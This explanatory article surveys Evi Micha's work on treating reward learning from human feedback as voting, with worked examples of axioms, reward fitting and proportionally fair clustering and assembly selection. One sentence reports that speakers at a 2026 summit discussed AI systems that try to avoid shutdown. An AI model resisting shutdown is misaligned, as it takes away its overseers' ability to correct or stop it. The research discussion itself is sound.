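# Evi Micha on social choice theory as a basis for aligning AI with human feedback

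## Who Evi Micha is, and why reward learning can be seen as voting

Evi Micha is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Micha's early work was on voting rules. Since 2023 Micha has also studied language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies train these models partly on human judgments. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one, and engineers combine all those choices into a single score that the model learns to maximise. Micha and several co-authors argue that when people disagree because they hold different values, settling on one score is a collective decision, and that whoever makes it should meet the standards that theorists apply to elections.

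### From voting rules to language models

Micha wrote two theses at the University of Patras in Greece under the computer scientist Ioannis Caragiannis, according to Micha's curriculum vitae. The first, in 2016, was on simple voting rules, and the second, in 2018, was on liquid democracy, a system in which voters can hand their vote to someone else, who can hand it on again. Micha then did a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Nisarg Shah. The dissertation, *Fair and Efficient Social Decision Making* (2023), covers pooled diagnostic tests in an epidemic, the random selection of citizens' assemblies, and fairness in clustering and peer review. In most of these cases, an algorithm makes a decision for a group of people who want or need different things. The dissertation won the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's *Best Doctoral Dissertation Award* for 2024, and Micha was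 one of two runners-up for IFAAMAS's *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award* for 2023, a prize for work on autonomous agents. The field is small, and past winners of the Lesser award include Shah, Shah's own supervisor Ariel Procaccia, and Vincent Conitzer, who came to much the same view of AI training as Micha at about the same time.

In September 2023 Micha joined Procaccia at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow. That month a team including both of them began the project that became *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* by Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024). Micha moved to USC in August 2024. Micha's homepage describes two threads of research. One is combining individual preferences into collective decisions, with uses from citizens' assemblies to AI alignment, and the other is fairness in AI systems, with uses from clustering to peer review. The description of Micha's 2024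 USC course, also titled *Fair and Efficient Social Decision Making*, lists "human alignment" and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending, as real-life applications of voting. Micha takes no position on catastrophic risk, timelines or regulation in the papers, slides and course material on alignment, or in *USC Institute on Ethics and Trust in Computing Launched Inaugural Summit*, Tang's (2026) account of a March 2026 talk, though two other speakers in the same session discussed AI systems that try to avoid shutdown.

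### How comparisons become a score

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company starts with a language model that can already produce text, samples pairs of responses to the same prompt, and asks annotators which response in each pair they prefer. Engineers then use the answers to fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a number, aiming to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Annotators can see only a tiny share of what a model might write, so the reward model has to predict their preferences for the rest.

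To get from "this one is better" to a number, engineers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Suppose response a has a score of 2 and response b a score of 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the chance that an annotator prefers a to b is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

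In practice, engineers don't know the scores in advance, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the annotators' answers most probable. If a and b are the only two responses and 70 of 100 annotators prefer a, the best gap between their scores is about 0.85, because the formula returns 70% at that gap.

How often the model gives the response that the other 30 preferred depends on how strongly the engineers then train it to maximise reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised case, in which training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β·r) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training. If a model at first gives a and b equally often, then with β at 1 it ends up giving a 70% of the time, which happens to match the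 annotators. With β at 5, it gives a almost 99% of the time and b, which 30 people preferred, about once in seventy tries.

### What a theory of voting has to offer

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. In reward learning, the annotators are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and the procedure that turns the annotators' comparisons into scores is the voting rule. The election result is the ranking of the responses by score.

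*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show that the choice of voting rule matters. Twenty-three voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, a candidate earns two points for each first place and one for each second. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Under instant runoff, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out and those ballots pass to the voters' next choice. C drops out with only six first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head contests, which here form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the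 narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. The three rules pick three different winners from the same ballots.

Every voting rule has drawbacks. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that work on any set of rankings, return a complete and consistent collective ranking, put A above B whenever everyone does, and decide the order of A and B only by how people rank those two against each other. He proved that with three or more candidates, the only such rule is dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Theorists have since spent decades working out which requirements to relax and what is lost by relaxing them.

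They work with axioms, which are properties that a fair or sensible rule ought to have. Two axioms matter most for Micha's work. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the learned reward ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if an achievable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the rule outputs that ranking. The ranking must be achievable because a reward model with limited flexibility cannot produce every possible ranking.

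### The argument that disagreement is not noise

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a one-page conference abstract, is the fullest statement of the case that Micha has written alone. It shares its title and much of its wording with the 2024 paper, so the argument belongs to all seven people who wrote that paper.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one score, the same for everybody, and that a person's choice reflects that score plus some random error. Under this assumption, two annotators who disagree are both trying to report the same hidden fact, and at least one of them has made an error. Micha grants that this view of voting is respectable and has a long history in social choice theory. Micha's first conference paper, written with Caragiannis in 2017, was about recovering a "ground truth ranking" from noisy votes.

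People can legitimately disagree about how an AI model should behave because they have different values or priorities. In the lecture slides *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha shows a column of annotators, each with their own reward function, and a single function that has to represent them all. When people disagree in this way, there is no hidden fact for maximum likelihood to recover, so it is no longer useful to judge rules by how reliably they find the truth. Micha proposes judging them by the axioms instead. The abstract reports that the standard method fails both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, while another rule satisfies both.

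The 70–30 split from earlier could come from two different populations. In the first, everybody would favour option a on reflection, but each person clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. In the second, 70 people firmly favour a and 30 firmly favour b. If each annotator answers once, the two datasets look identical, and so do the fitted scores. In the first population, it makes sense to train hard towards a, and recruiting more annotators will make the engineers more certain that they are right. In the second, more annotators will only measure the division more precisely. Telling the two apart requires asking the same people again and seeing who changes their answer.

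The noise assumption is often fair for some kinds of prompt. Whether a sum is correct or a program runs does not depend on anybody's values, and most people agree that a chatbot should not help plan a burglary. Halpern and colleagues accept that standard methods have done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Voting theory also provides an argument for the truth-seeking view. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on "epistemic democracy", the use of votes to settle questions of fact, as a reason to expect broader input to make models more accurate. The noise assumption looks much less fair for a question about abortion, or about how blunt to be with someone who is grieving. Many prompts mix facts and values. In an answer about a medicine, the right dose is a factual matter, but how many warnings to include is largely a matter of taste and priorities.

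AI companies often use the Bradley–Terry formula only as a convenient curve to fit to the share of people who prefer each response, without believing in a universal hidden score. An engineer might raise this as an objection to Micha's argument, but the argument needs little more than this. If the formula only summarises a divided population, then fitting it is a way of combining preferences, and it is reasonable to ask how good a way it is.

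It is less clear that real disagreement calls for axioms. One could respond to a split without forcing a common answer. Conitzer and colleagues discuss building separate AI systems for separate groups, much as a dinner party might split between two restaurants, though the systems could then come into conflict. One could also want to know how strongly people feel, which a simple comparison does not record. Some election norms may not carry over either. Voting theorists usually want every ballot to count equally, but Conitzer and colleagues note that an AI developer may have reason to give experienced evaluators more weight. Micha says only that the axiomatic approach "may be more suitable" when preferences truly differ.

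Disagreement can also be illegitimate, as when an annotator is malicious or holds views that nearly everyone else finds abhorrent. According to Tang's report of the March 2026 talk, Micha suggested replacing the single reward function with a "committee" of several, and using social choice theory to define which opinions are outliers and exclude them. A mathematical definition is useful because people can inspect how opinions are excluded. It does not prove that the excluded people are wrong, since a minority far from the consensus may still have a good point.

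Halpern and colleagues also set out limits to the comparison with elections. A ballot paper lists all the candidates, whereas a language model can write an unlimited number of responses, most of which no annotator will see. The scores therefore have to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. Users also interact with the trained model rather than the reward model, so a reward that is fair to annotators may still lead to a model that is not. These limits don't refute the claim that someone is combining preferences, but they mean that results about elections need reworking before they apply.

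### An idea with several owners

Conitzer and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also saw the connection. Their position paper, which contains proposals but no theorems, drew on a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, three months into the Harvard project. They ask whose feedback companies should collect, in what form, and how to combine it, and they suggest adding an explicit voting step to RLHF. In that step, several people rank the same responses, and a chosen voting rule merges the rankings before engineers fit the reward model. Micha and co-authors examine the voting rule already implicit in the standard method, whereas Conitzer's group wants developers to choose one openly.

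Ge and colleagues list that paper among nine independent ones that appeared while they were working, three of them position papers. They also build on a 2020 study of voting axioms and pairwise comparisons that Procaccia wrote with Ritesh Noothigattu and Dominik Peters. The idea was already circulating among specialists in voting, but it was new to people who trained models. Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher and one of Conitzer's co-authors, admitted in Interconnects' *Reinventing LLM alignment* that before the Berkeley workshop he had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics dealt with these problems. By the autumn of 2026 the idea was part of Aaron Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* at the University of Pennsylvania, whose opening unit includes "RLHF as social aggregation" and has both papers on its reading list.

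## Proportional fairness in clustering, 2020 to 2026

Several years before the alignment papers, Micha worked on another problem in which one decision has to serve many people. Suppose a city can afford three parks and has to decide where to put them. Computer scientists treat this as a form of clustering, in which n people are points in a space, a planner picks k locations called centres, and each person wants a centre nearby. The points can be places on a map, but they can also represent opinions, or people described by age and education. The distances only have to obey the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

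K-means, a common clustering method, minimises the sum of squared distances from people to their nearest centres. If there are twelve people on a line, four at 0, four at 10, two at 1,000 and two at 2,000, and k = 3, k-means puts the centres at 5, 1,000 and 2,000, for a total of 8 × 5² = 200. The four people at 0 are a third of the population, so they might expect one of the three centres for themselves, but they share one with the four people at 10, while each remote pair gets its own.

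Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, proposed a standard that rules this out. Any group of at least n/k people may object if there is an unused location closer to every one of them than their nearest centre. Later papers say the centres are in the core if no group can object. In the example n/k is 4, so the four people at 0 can object to the k-means solution by asking for a centre at 0. Centres at 0, 10 and 1,500 leave no group with an objection. The first eight people have a centre exactly where they are, and no location is less than 500 from both 1,000 and 2,000, so the other four can't agree on a better one. K-means would never choose this solution because it raises the sum of squares from 200 to a million.

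Sometimes every choice of centres leaves some group with an objection. For example, suppose six people are at the corners of two identical equilateral triangles, far apart, and k = 3. One triangle gets at most one centre, and wherever it goes, two of the three people there can name a spot between them that is closer to both. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, the α-core, in which a group may object only if each member's distance would shrink by more than a factor of α. With α = 2, somebody 10 km from a park may object only if the new one would be less than 5 km away. A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee, and α = 1 gives the core itself.

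### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Greedy Capture, that always achieves a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

1. Grow a ball around every permitted location, all at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains at least n/k people whom no ball has yet captured, open a centre there and set those people aside.
3. Let the open balls keep growing, and set aside anyone they reach.
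4. Stop when nobody is left.

Each new centre is assigned at least n/k previously unassigned people, so there can be at most k centres. In the example, the balls at 0 and 10 open immediately, with four people each. At radius 500, the ball around 1,500 reaches the remaining four, which completes the fair solution.

The factor follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose a group wants to move to a new location y, and let R be the distance from y to its farthest member. Let i be the first member that any ball captured, and x the centre of that ball. A ball around y would have captured the whole group at radius R, so i must be within R of x. If i is at distance tR from y, then moving from x to y cuts i's distance by a factor of at most 1/t. The farthest member is at most R + tR + R from x, going by way of y and i, so moving cuts that member's distance by a factor of at most 2 + t. As t grows,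 the first limit falls and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at t = √2 − 1, where both are 1 + √2.

Micha and Shah (2020), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, improved the factor to 2 for straight-line (Euclidean) distance when centres may go anywhere. Their proof uses a fact known to Apollonius, that the points at least twice as close to y as to x fill a ball whose radius is two thirds of the distance d between x and y. If everyone in a group would gain by more than a factor of 2 from moving to y, the whole group fits inside that ball. The first member whom Greedy Capture reached must then be at most 2d/3 from x and less than d/3 from y. These distances add up to less than d, which is impossible.

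The argument depends on straight-line distance. For city-block distance, Micha and Shah found cases where Greedy Capture does no better than 1 + √2. They also proved that the exact core is always achievable on a line, by putting a centre at every n/k-th person, and on a tree (a network without loops). For straight-line distance in two or more dimensions, they used the triangles to show that no method can guarantee a factor below 2/√3, about 1.155. They suspected that this factor might be achievable, which would be a large improvement on 2.

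### The 2026 results

For general spaces, Chen and colleagues had shown that no method can guarantee a factor below 2, and for seven years nobody narrowed the gap between 2 and 2.414. In June 2026, Cookson, Deltl and Oh raised the lower bound to 2.1508 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*. They first proved that they could study a simpler problem with a single centre, in which any majority may object. Then they drew an arrow from each location to every other location that a majority would find closer by more than the chosen factor. If every location has an arrow leaving it, the arrows must form a cycle, like the head-to-head contests in the 23-voter election. A computer search over such cycles produced the new bound.

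Two months later, the same team settled an important special case. Cookson, Deltl and Oh's *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) considers problems where every person's own location is a permitted centre, as when picking a few people to represent the rest. A factor of 2 is then always achievable, and it is the best possible for such problems in general. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the proof. The model first failed on the full problem but solved the case of a single centre. The researchers gave it that solution and suggested looking for a similar strategy. It then produced the general proof, which they checked and rewrote.

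The proof lets the planner open fractions of centres. A 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf guarantees a fractional solution to which no group objects, and rounding it to whole centres worsens the guarantee by a factor of 2. This proves that a good set of centres exists, but nobody knows whether the fractional solution can be computed quickly, so Greedy Capture is still the practical choice. When centres cannot be placed at some people's locations, the best possible factor is known only to lie between 2.1508 and 2.414.

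### When people care about who shares their cluster

Some clustering problems have no centres. In clustered federated learning, for example, organisations form groups and each group trains a shared model on its members' data, so an organisation wants partners whose data resemble its own. *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) adapts the core to such problems. Each person has a loss, which measures how bad a given cluster would be for them. A group of at least n/k people may object if forming their own cluster would reduce every member's loss by more than a factor of α.

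If losses can be arbitrary, no finite α is always achievable. Take four people and two clusters, so that any pair may object. Nobody can stand Dan. Ann, Bea and Cat each want to be in a pair, and Ann would most like to be with Bea, Bea with Cat, and Cat with Ann. If Dan is alone, any two of the other three would rather leave as a pair. If Dan is with Ann, she can leave with Cat, who is with Bea but prefers Ann, and the same thing happens if Dan is with Bea or Cat. If Dan has two or more companions, two of them can leave together. Caragiannis and colleagues give the intolerable clusters infinite loss and the ideal pairs zero loss, so each objector's loss always falls by an infinite factor.

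Losses based on distance are easier to handle. When a person's loss is the distance to the farthest member of their cluster, a version of Greedy Capture always finds a clustering in the 2-core. It grows balls around people and stops growing each ball once it has captured n/k of them, because adding another person could increase the loss of those already inside. Caragiannis and colleagues asked whether a clustering in the exact core always exists for this loss. *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does not, using an example with nine people and three clusters in which no clustering achieves a factor below about 1.149.

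Average distance to the other members is arguably the more realistic loss for federated learning, but the results for it are weaker. No factor below (1 + √3)/2, about 1.366, is always achievable. The best guarantee Caragiannis and colleagues proved grows with cluster size and is 17 for clusters of ten people. They left open whether some fixed factor is achievable for clusters of every size.

They got better results with a weaker standard, fully justified representation (FJR). Under FJR, a group may object only if every member's loss in the new cluster would be lower than the lowest loss any member has now. Suppose two people have losses of 2 and 10, and would have losses of 1 and 5 if they formed a new cluster. They may object under the core because both would gain, but not under FJR, because one of them would have a loss of 5, which is higher than the current lowest loss of 2.

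An FJR clustering always exists, whatever the losses. To build one, the planner finds the group of at least n/k people whose highest loss would be smallest, makes it a cluster, and repeats with whoever is left. In any group that might later object, the first member to go into a cluster did so while the whole group was still available. The planner therefore chose a cluster whose highest loss was no greater than the group's would have been, so that member has no grounds to object. Finding the best group each time can take impractically long, but Greedy Capture gets within a factor of 4 of FJR for average distance and 2 for maximum distance. In tests on three real datasets, it came much closer to both standards than two popular methods, k-means++ and k-medoids, but did modestly worse on the objectives those methods are designed to minimise.

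People may also care about both the centre of their cluster and its other members. Students put into project groups have views on the topic and on their teammates, and close friends may want different topics. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (Cookson, Shah and Yu, 2025) adds each person's distance to the centre to their distance to the farthest member, and allows a different distance measure for each. The earlier algorithms all fail on this problem. The paper uses a new algorithm to prove that a clustering in the 3-core always exists, and a faster version achieves a factor of about 6.5.

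### Selecting a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly at random, who deliberate on a public question. If organisers draw k names at random from a population of n, everyone has the same chance of selection, k/n, but an unlucky draw can leave out a large group. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) sought a selection method that gives everyone an equal chance and makes every possible panel close to the core. A panel is in the core if no group has an objection to it. A group with a share s of the population may propose up to s × k panel members, and it has an objection if they would represent all its members better than the panel does. To measure representation, Ebadian and Micha place people in a space where similar people are near each other. How well a panel represents someone depends on the distance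 to their q-th closest panel member, where q is 1 for a person who wants one similar member, 2 for a person who wants two, and so on.

Their algorithm, FairGreedyCapture, grows balls as before. When a ball has enough people in it to fill one seat, the algorithm runs a lottery among them for that seat instead of giving it to the person in the middle. It then combines these lotteries into a single lottery over whole panels that gives everyone a chance of exactly k/n. Every panel this lottery can select is within a factor of 6 of the core, for all values of q at once. No method with equal chances can guarantee a factor below 2, and Cookson, Deltl and Oh list closing the gap between 2 and 6 as an open problem. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) extends the approach to permanent assemblies with rotating panels, where a group too small for a seat on every panel can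 still have one on some of them.

A plain random draw offers no such guarantee except when q equals k. In Ebadian and Micha's experiments on two demographic datasets, plain draws did about as well as FairGreedyCapture when q was large or people were well spread out, but often failed badly when q was small and people formed tight groups.

### Protecting groups without naming them

Organisers usually protect groups with quotas, for instance by requiring that half the panel be women. They must decide in advance which groups count, and the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of seats. Ebadian and Micha point out that quotas for gender and race together, plus a separate one for income, may still leave high-income black women without a seat. The core covers every group that is large enough, including groups the organisers didn't identify. It also limits how far each person can be from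 the nearest centre. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, draw the smallest circle around a person that contains n/k people. If the centres are in the α-core and people's own locations are permitted as centres, that person's nearest centre is at most 1 + α times the circle's radius away.

The core's protection is less proportional than it sounds when people care only about their nearest centre. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 10,000 people at one point, 1,000 at another and eleven centres to place. Placing one centre with the 10,000 and ten with the 1,000 satisfies the core, because everybody has a centre at distance zero. That matters little for radio masts with unlimited capacity, but a great deal for votes on a panel. The paper proposes a different axiom that requires a proportional number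 of centres nearby, and proves that it is always achievable. FairGreedyCapture avoids the problem by stopping each ball from growing once it opens, so the 10,000 get ten centres.

Someone also has to choose how to measure distance between people. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), including Micha, asked about 1,700 people in the UK which of two hypothetical panel members would represent them better. Shared politics mattered more than any demographic trait, and so did shared concern about climate change when the assembly was about climate. A model based on distance predicted the choices of new respondents better than simple matching rules did, which gives some support to treating representation as a matter of distance, though the model missed part of how people judged. In simulations, panels with quotas for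 demographics and party but not for climate concern matched the spread of views on climate no better than panels drawn purely at random. A distance measure that leaves out climate concern could well have the same problem, since it would place people who disagree about the climate close together if they were alike in other ways.

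## The 2024 axioms paper and the replies to it

In their 2024 axioms paper, Micha, Ge and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward function can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The way engineers describe responses matters as much here as the choice of distance measure does in the clustering work, where it determines which groups an algorithm can protect.

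### The linear model

In their model, each response has a fixed list of d numerical features, and a reward is a list of weights, one per feature. A response's score is the weighted sum of its features:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

This matches one way engineers build reward models in practice. They take a trained language model, remove its last layer, use its outputs as features, and fit only the weights on those features. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of features, with personal weights that the engineers don't know. The engineers must turn everybody's rankings into a single set of weights.

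Some rankings can't be produced by any choice of weights. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from 2 down to 0 and a negative weight does the reverse, so only two of the six possible rankings are achievable, and the middle response can never come first.

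Unanimity requires the reward to follow any preference that all annotators share, and pairwise majority consistency requires it to reproduce the majority ranking. The second axiom applies only if the majorities don't form a cycle and some set of weights can produce that ranking.

The example below, adapted from the paper's proof, has four responses and three annotators. Two annotators weight the features by (1, 3) and the third by (−1, 0).

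| Response | Features | Score for the two | Score for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The two rank the responses a, b, d, c, and the third ranks them d, c, b, a. All three prefer d to c, but the third disagrees with the other two about every other pair.

### How a fitted reward can overrule everybody

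If engineers could give each response any score they liked, Bradley–Terry fitting would preserve that agreement. It would rank responses by their Borda scores, which here means their average chance of beating a random rival. In the example, a has a Borda score of 2/3, b and d have 5/9, and c has 2/9. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual one, and the predicted chance rises with the fitted score, so the fitted scores and Borda scores rank the responses in the same order. This ensures unanimity, because anyone who prefers c to some third response must also prefer d to it, which gives d the higher Borda score. It does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, however. Two of the three annotators prefer b to d, yet b and d tie.

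With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry fit gives weights of about (0.337, 0.195). Response a then scores 0.868, b scores 0.531, c scores 0 and d scores −0.0024, so c ranks above d even though all three annotators prefer d. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority ranking is a, b, d, c and a linear reward can produce it.

This happens because the scores of all four responses depend on the same two weights. For d to outscore c, the second weight must be more than twice the first, which means b must score more than three quarters of what a scores. At the best fit, b scores only 61% of what a scores. Each of the five disputed pairs splits two to one, and a score gap of about 0.69 would fit each one best on its own. Raising b towards a shrinks the gap between them and makes the disputed pairs fit worse overall. The best weights that give c and d equal scores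 add 0.016 to the loss on the disputed pairs and reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by only 0.004. The reduction is small because the features of c and d are so similar that only very large weights could separate their scores.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a budget. If everybody agreed about everything, the weights could keep growing until even tiny differences counted. When people disagree, large gaps increase the loss, which limits the size of the weights, so the fit gives priority to pairs that are numerous or far apart.

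Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 generalises the example to every convex loss of the kinds engineers normally use, including the hinge, exponential and Bradley–Terry losses. For each loss, some set of responses and annotators leads to a violation of both axioms. The published proof mistakenly lists weights of (1, 1) for the larger group, which would make that group prefer c to d, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected.

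### Rules that use only majorities

An obvious repair is to penalise the reward only for disagreeing with the majority's verdict on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If an achievable ranking agrees with every majority, scaling up the weights that produce it brings the total penalty arbitrarily close to zero, whereas any other ranking leaves a penalty on at least one pair that can't be brought near zero. In the four-response example, the repair gives the correct ranking, a, b, d, c.

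This repair can still violate unanimity. Theorem 3.7 shows that, when the reward is linear, every rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair will also sometimes contradict a preference that all annotators share. The proof uses five annotators and nine responses with four features. Eight of the responses have 1 or −1 for one feature and 0 for the others, and the ninth, s, has 1/5 for all four. A majority of the annotators prefers s to each of the other eight.

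Any linear reward must place some other response t above s. The score of s is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest weight, ignoring signs, and one of the other eight responses scores exactly that largest weight. For each possible t, Ge and colleagues find a group of five annotators who all prefer s to t, and every group produces the same majorities. A rule that uses only majority directions can't distinguish these groups, so whatever reward it outputs will rank some t above s even when all five annotators in one group prefer s.

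Ordinary elections don't have this problem. Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat head to head, uses only the direction of each majority and always respects unanimity. This is possible because the rule can output any ranking.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Ge and colleagues adapt Copeland's rule to linear rewards and add unanimity as an explicit constraint. They call the result leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality.

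1. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses that it beats by a majority.
2. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and rule out any ranking that reverses one of them.
3. Put in first place the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can rank first without breaking step 2.
4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the ranking.

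In the example, the Copeland scores are 3 for a, 2 for b, 1 for d and 0 for c, and the only unanimous pair is d over c. The weights (1, 3) can put a first, b second and d third, so the rule returns a, b, d, c. Under the paper's assumptions, the rule always has a ranking to return, because every annotator's own ranking is achievable and agrees with all the unanimous pairs.

The rule satisfies four axioms. Step 2 guarantees unanimity. Pairwise majority consistency holds because any majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking, which the rule returns whenever it is achievable. The rule also satisfies majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Majority consistency requires a response that most annotators rank first to come first. Winner monotonicity requires the top response to stay on top if an annotator moves it up.

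Testing whether a response can take a given place means solving a linear program, a standard calculation that either finds weights satisfying a list of inequalities or shows that none exist. With m responses, the rule requires solving at most m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, which is ten for the example and about two million for 2,000 responses.

The rule can fail the combined-group test, which requires that if two groups of annotators separately lead to the same ranking, the combined group leads to it too. Ge and colleagues also tried a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the achievable ranking with the fewest disagreements with annotators. It passes the combined-group test and pairwise majority consistency but fails unanimity, and when they impose unanimity on it, it fails the combined-group test. The rule also settles only the order of the responses. Multiplying all the weights by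 ten makes no difference to the axioms, but it matters a great deal when engineers train a language model on the scores.

Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. They also assume that each annotator ranks all the responses, which nobody would do in practice. This assumption strengthens the negative theorems, since Bradley–Terry fitting fails even with complete information. They point out that the new rule needs only to know which response in each pair the majority prefers and which pairs are unanimous, and that engineers could estimate both from a sample. Majorities are easy to estimate, but one careless click among a thousand annotators would make a unanimous pair look contested.

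Nasipuri and colleagues object to a different assumption, that every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the chosen features. Nobody can check this without collecting full rankings. If it is false, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous pairs, and then the rule cannot even choose what to rank first.

### More flexible reward models

Nonlinear rewards can have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, and note that engineers often train the features along with the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the annotators' rewards linear but made the fitted reward more flexible. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can still violate both axioms when the fitted reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They also proved that it can violate unanimity when the fitted reward is a neural network with suitably limited parameters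 and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

The proofs fix the reward model first and then construct too many responses for it to score freely. For polynomials of degree k, the construction needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten. With fewer responses, the problem may not arise. For example, a reward with two weights can give any three responses any scores, provided their features don't lie on a line, so the free-score result applies and unanimity holds. The theorems therefore show that more flexible rewards of these kinds can still fail, but not that a reward model with billions of parameters would fail on a dataset of realistic size.

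Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that better features also have a drawback. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Features too crude to distinguish x from z force them to have the same score, even though most annotators prefer z. Features that distinguish all three expose the cycle, which no scores can fit. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into a part due to crude features, which shrinks as features improve, and a part due to such conflicts, which can grow. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A reward model could in principle give extra features no weight, so the rise beyond that point is presumably due to imperfect fitting.

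### Changing the comparison data

Hollender and Kraiczy got a positive result by changing which responses are compared. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length in feature space. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, fitting a linear reward with Bradley–Terry or a similar loss always respects unanimity, as long as at least two annotators have different directions of preference. This holds for all pairs of responses, including ones that nobody compared. Covering all directions evenly is not enough without equal lengths, as they show with a counterexample whose proof they completed using OpenAI's GPT-6.

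Engineers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before fitting. In the four-response example, this changes the weights to about (−0.4, 2.0) and puts d above c, even though the six comparisons are far from evenly spread, but it also puts b above a, which two of the three annotators oppose. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, and they question whether it is a good requirement in that setting. If 51% of annotators favour one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse it. Their suggestion that a compromise is often preferable is a reasonable objection to the axiom itself.

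They also argue that the model suits written principles better than large groups of people. Some companies train models with a short list of principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, and an annotator or an AI model judges which of two responses better satisfies each one. If each principle counts as a voter, a rule that violates unanimity can give a lower reward to a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than the other. One response will often be better on all three principles, but thousands of people will almost never all prefer the same one. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is rare among annotators, but think the axiom is worth studying because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest possible consensus.

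### Evidence on whether it matters in practice

The theorems prove that violations exist, but not that they are large. In the example, c outscores d by only 0.0024. If a language model initially gave c and d equally often, training with β = 1 would make c about 0.24% more likely than d, which no user would notice. Stronger training would widen the difference, and real violations could be larger, but the proof relies on two almost identical responses.

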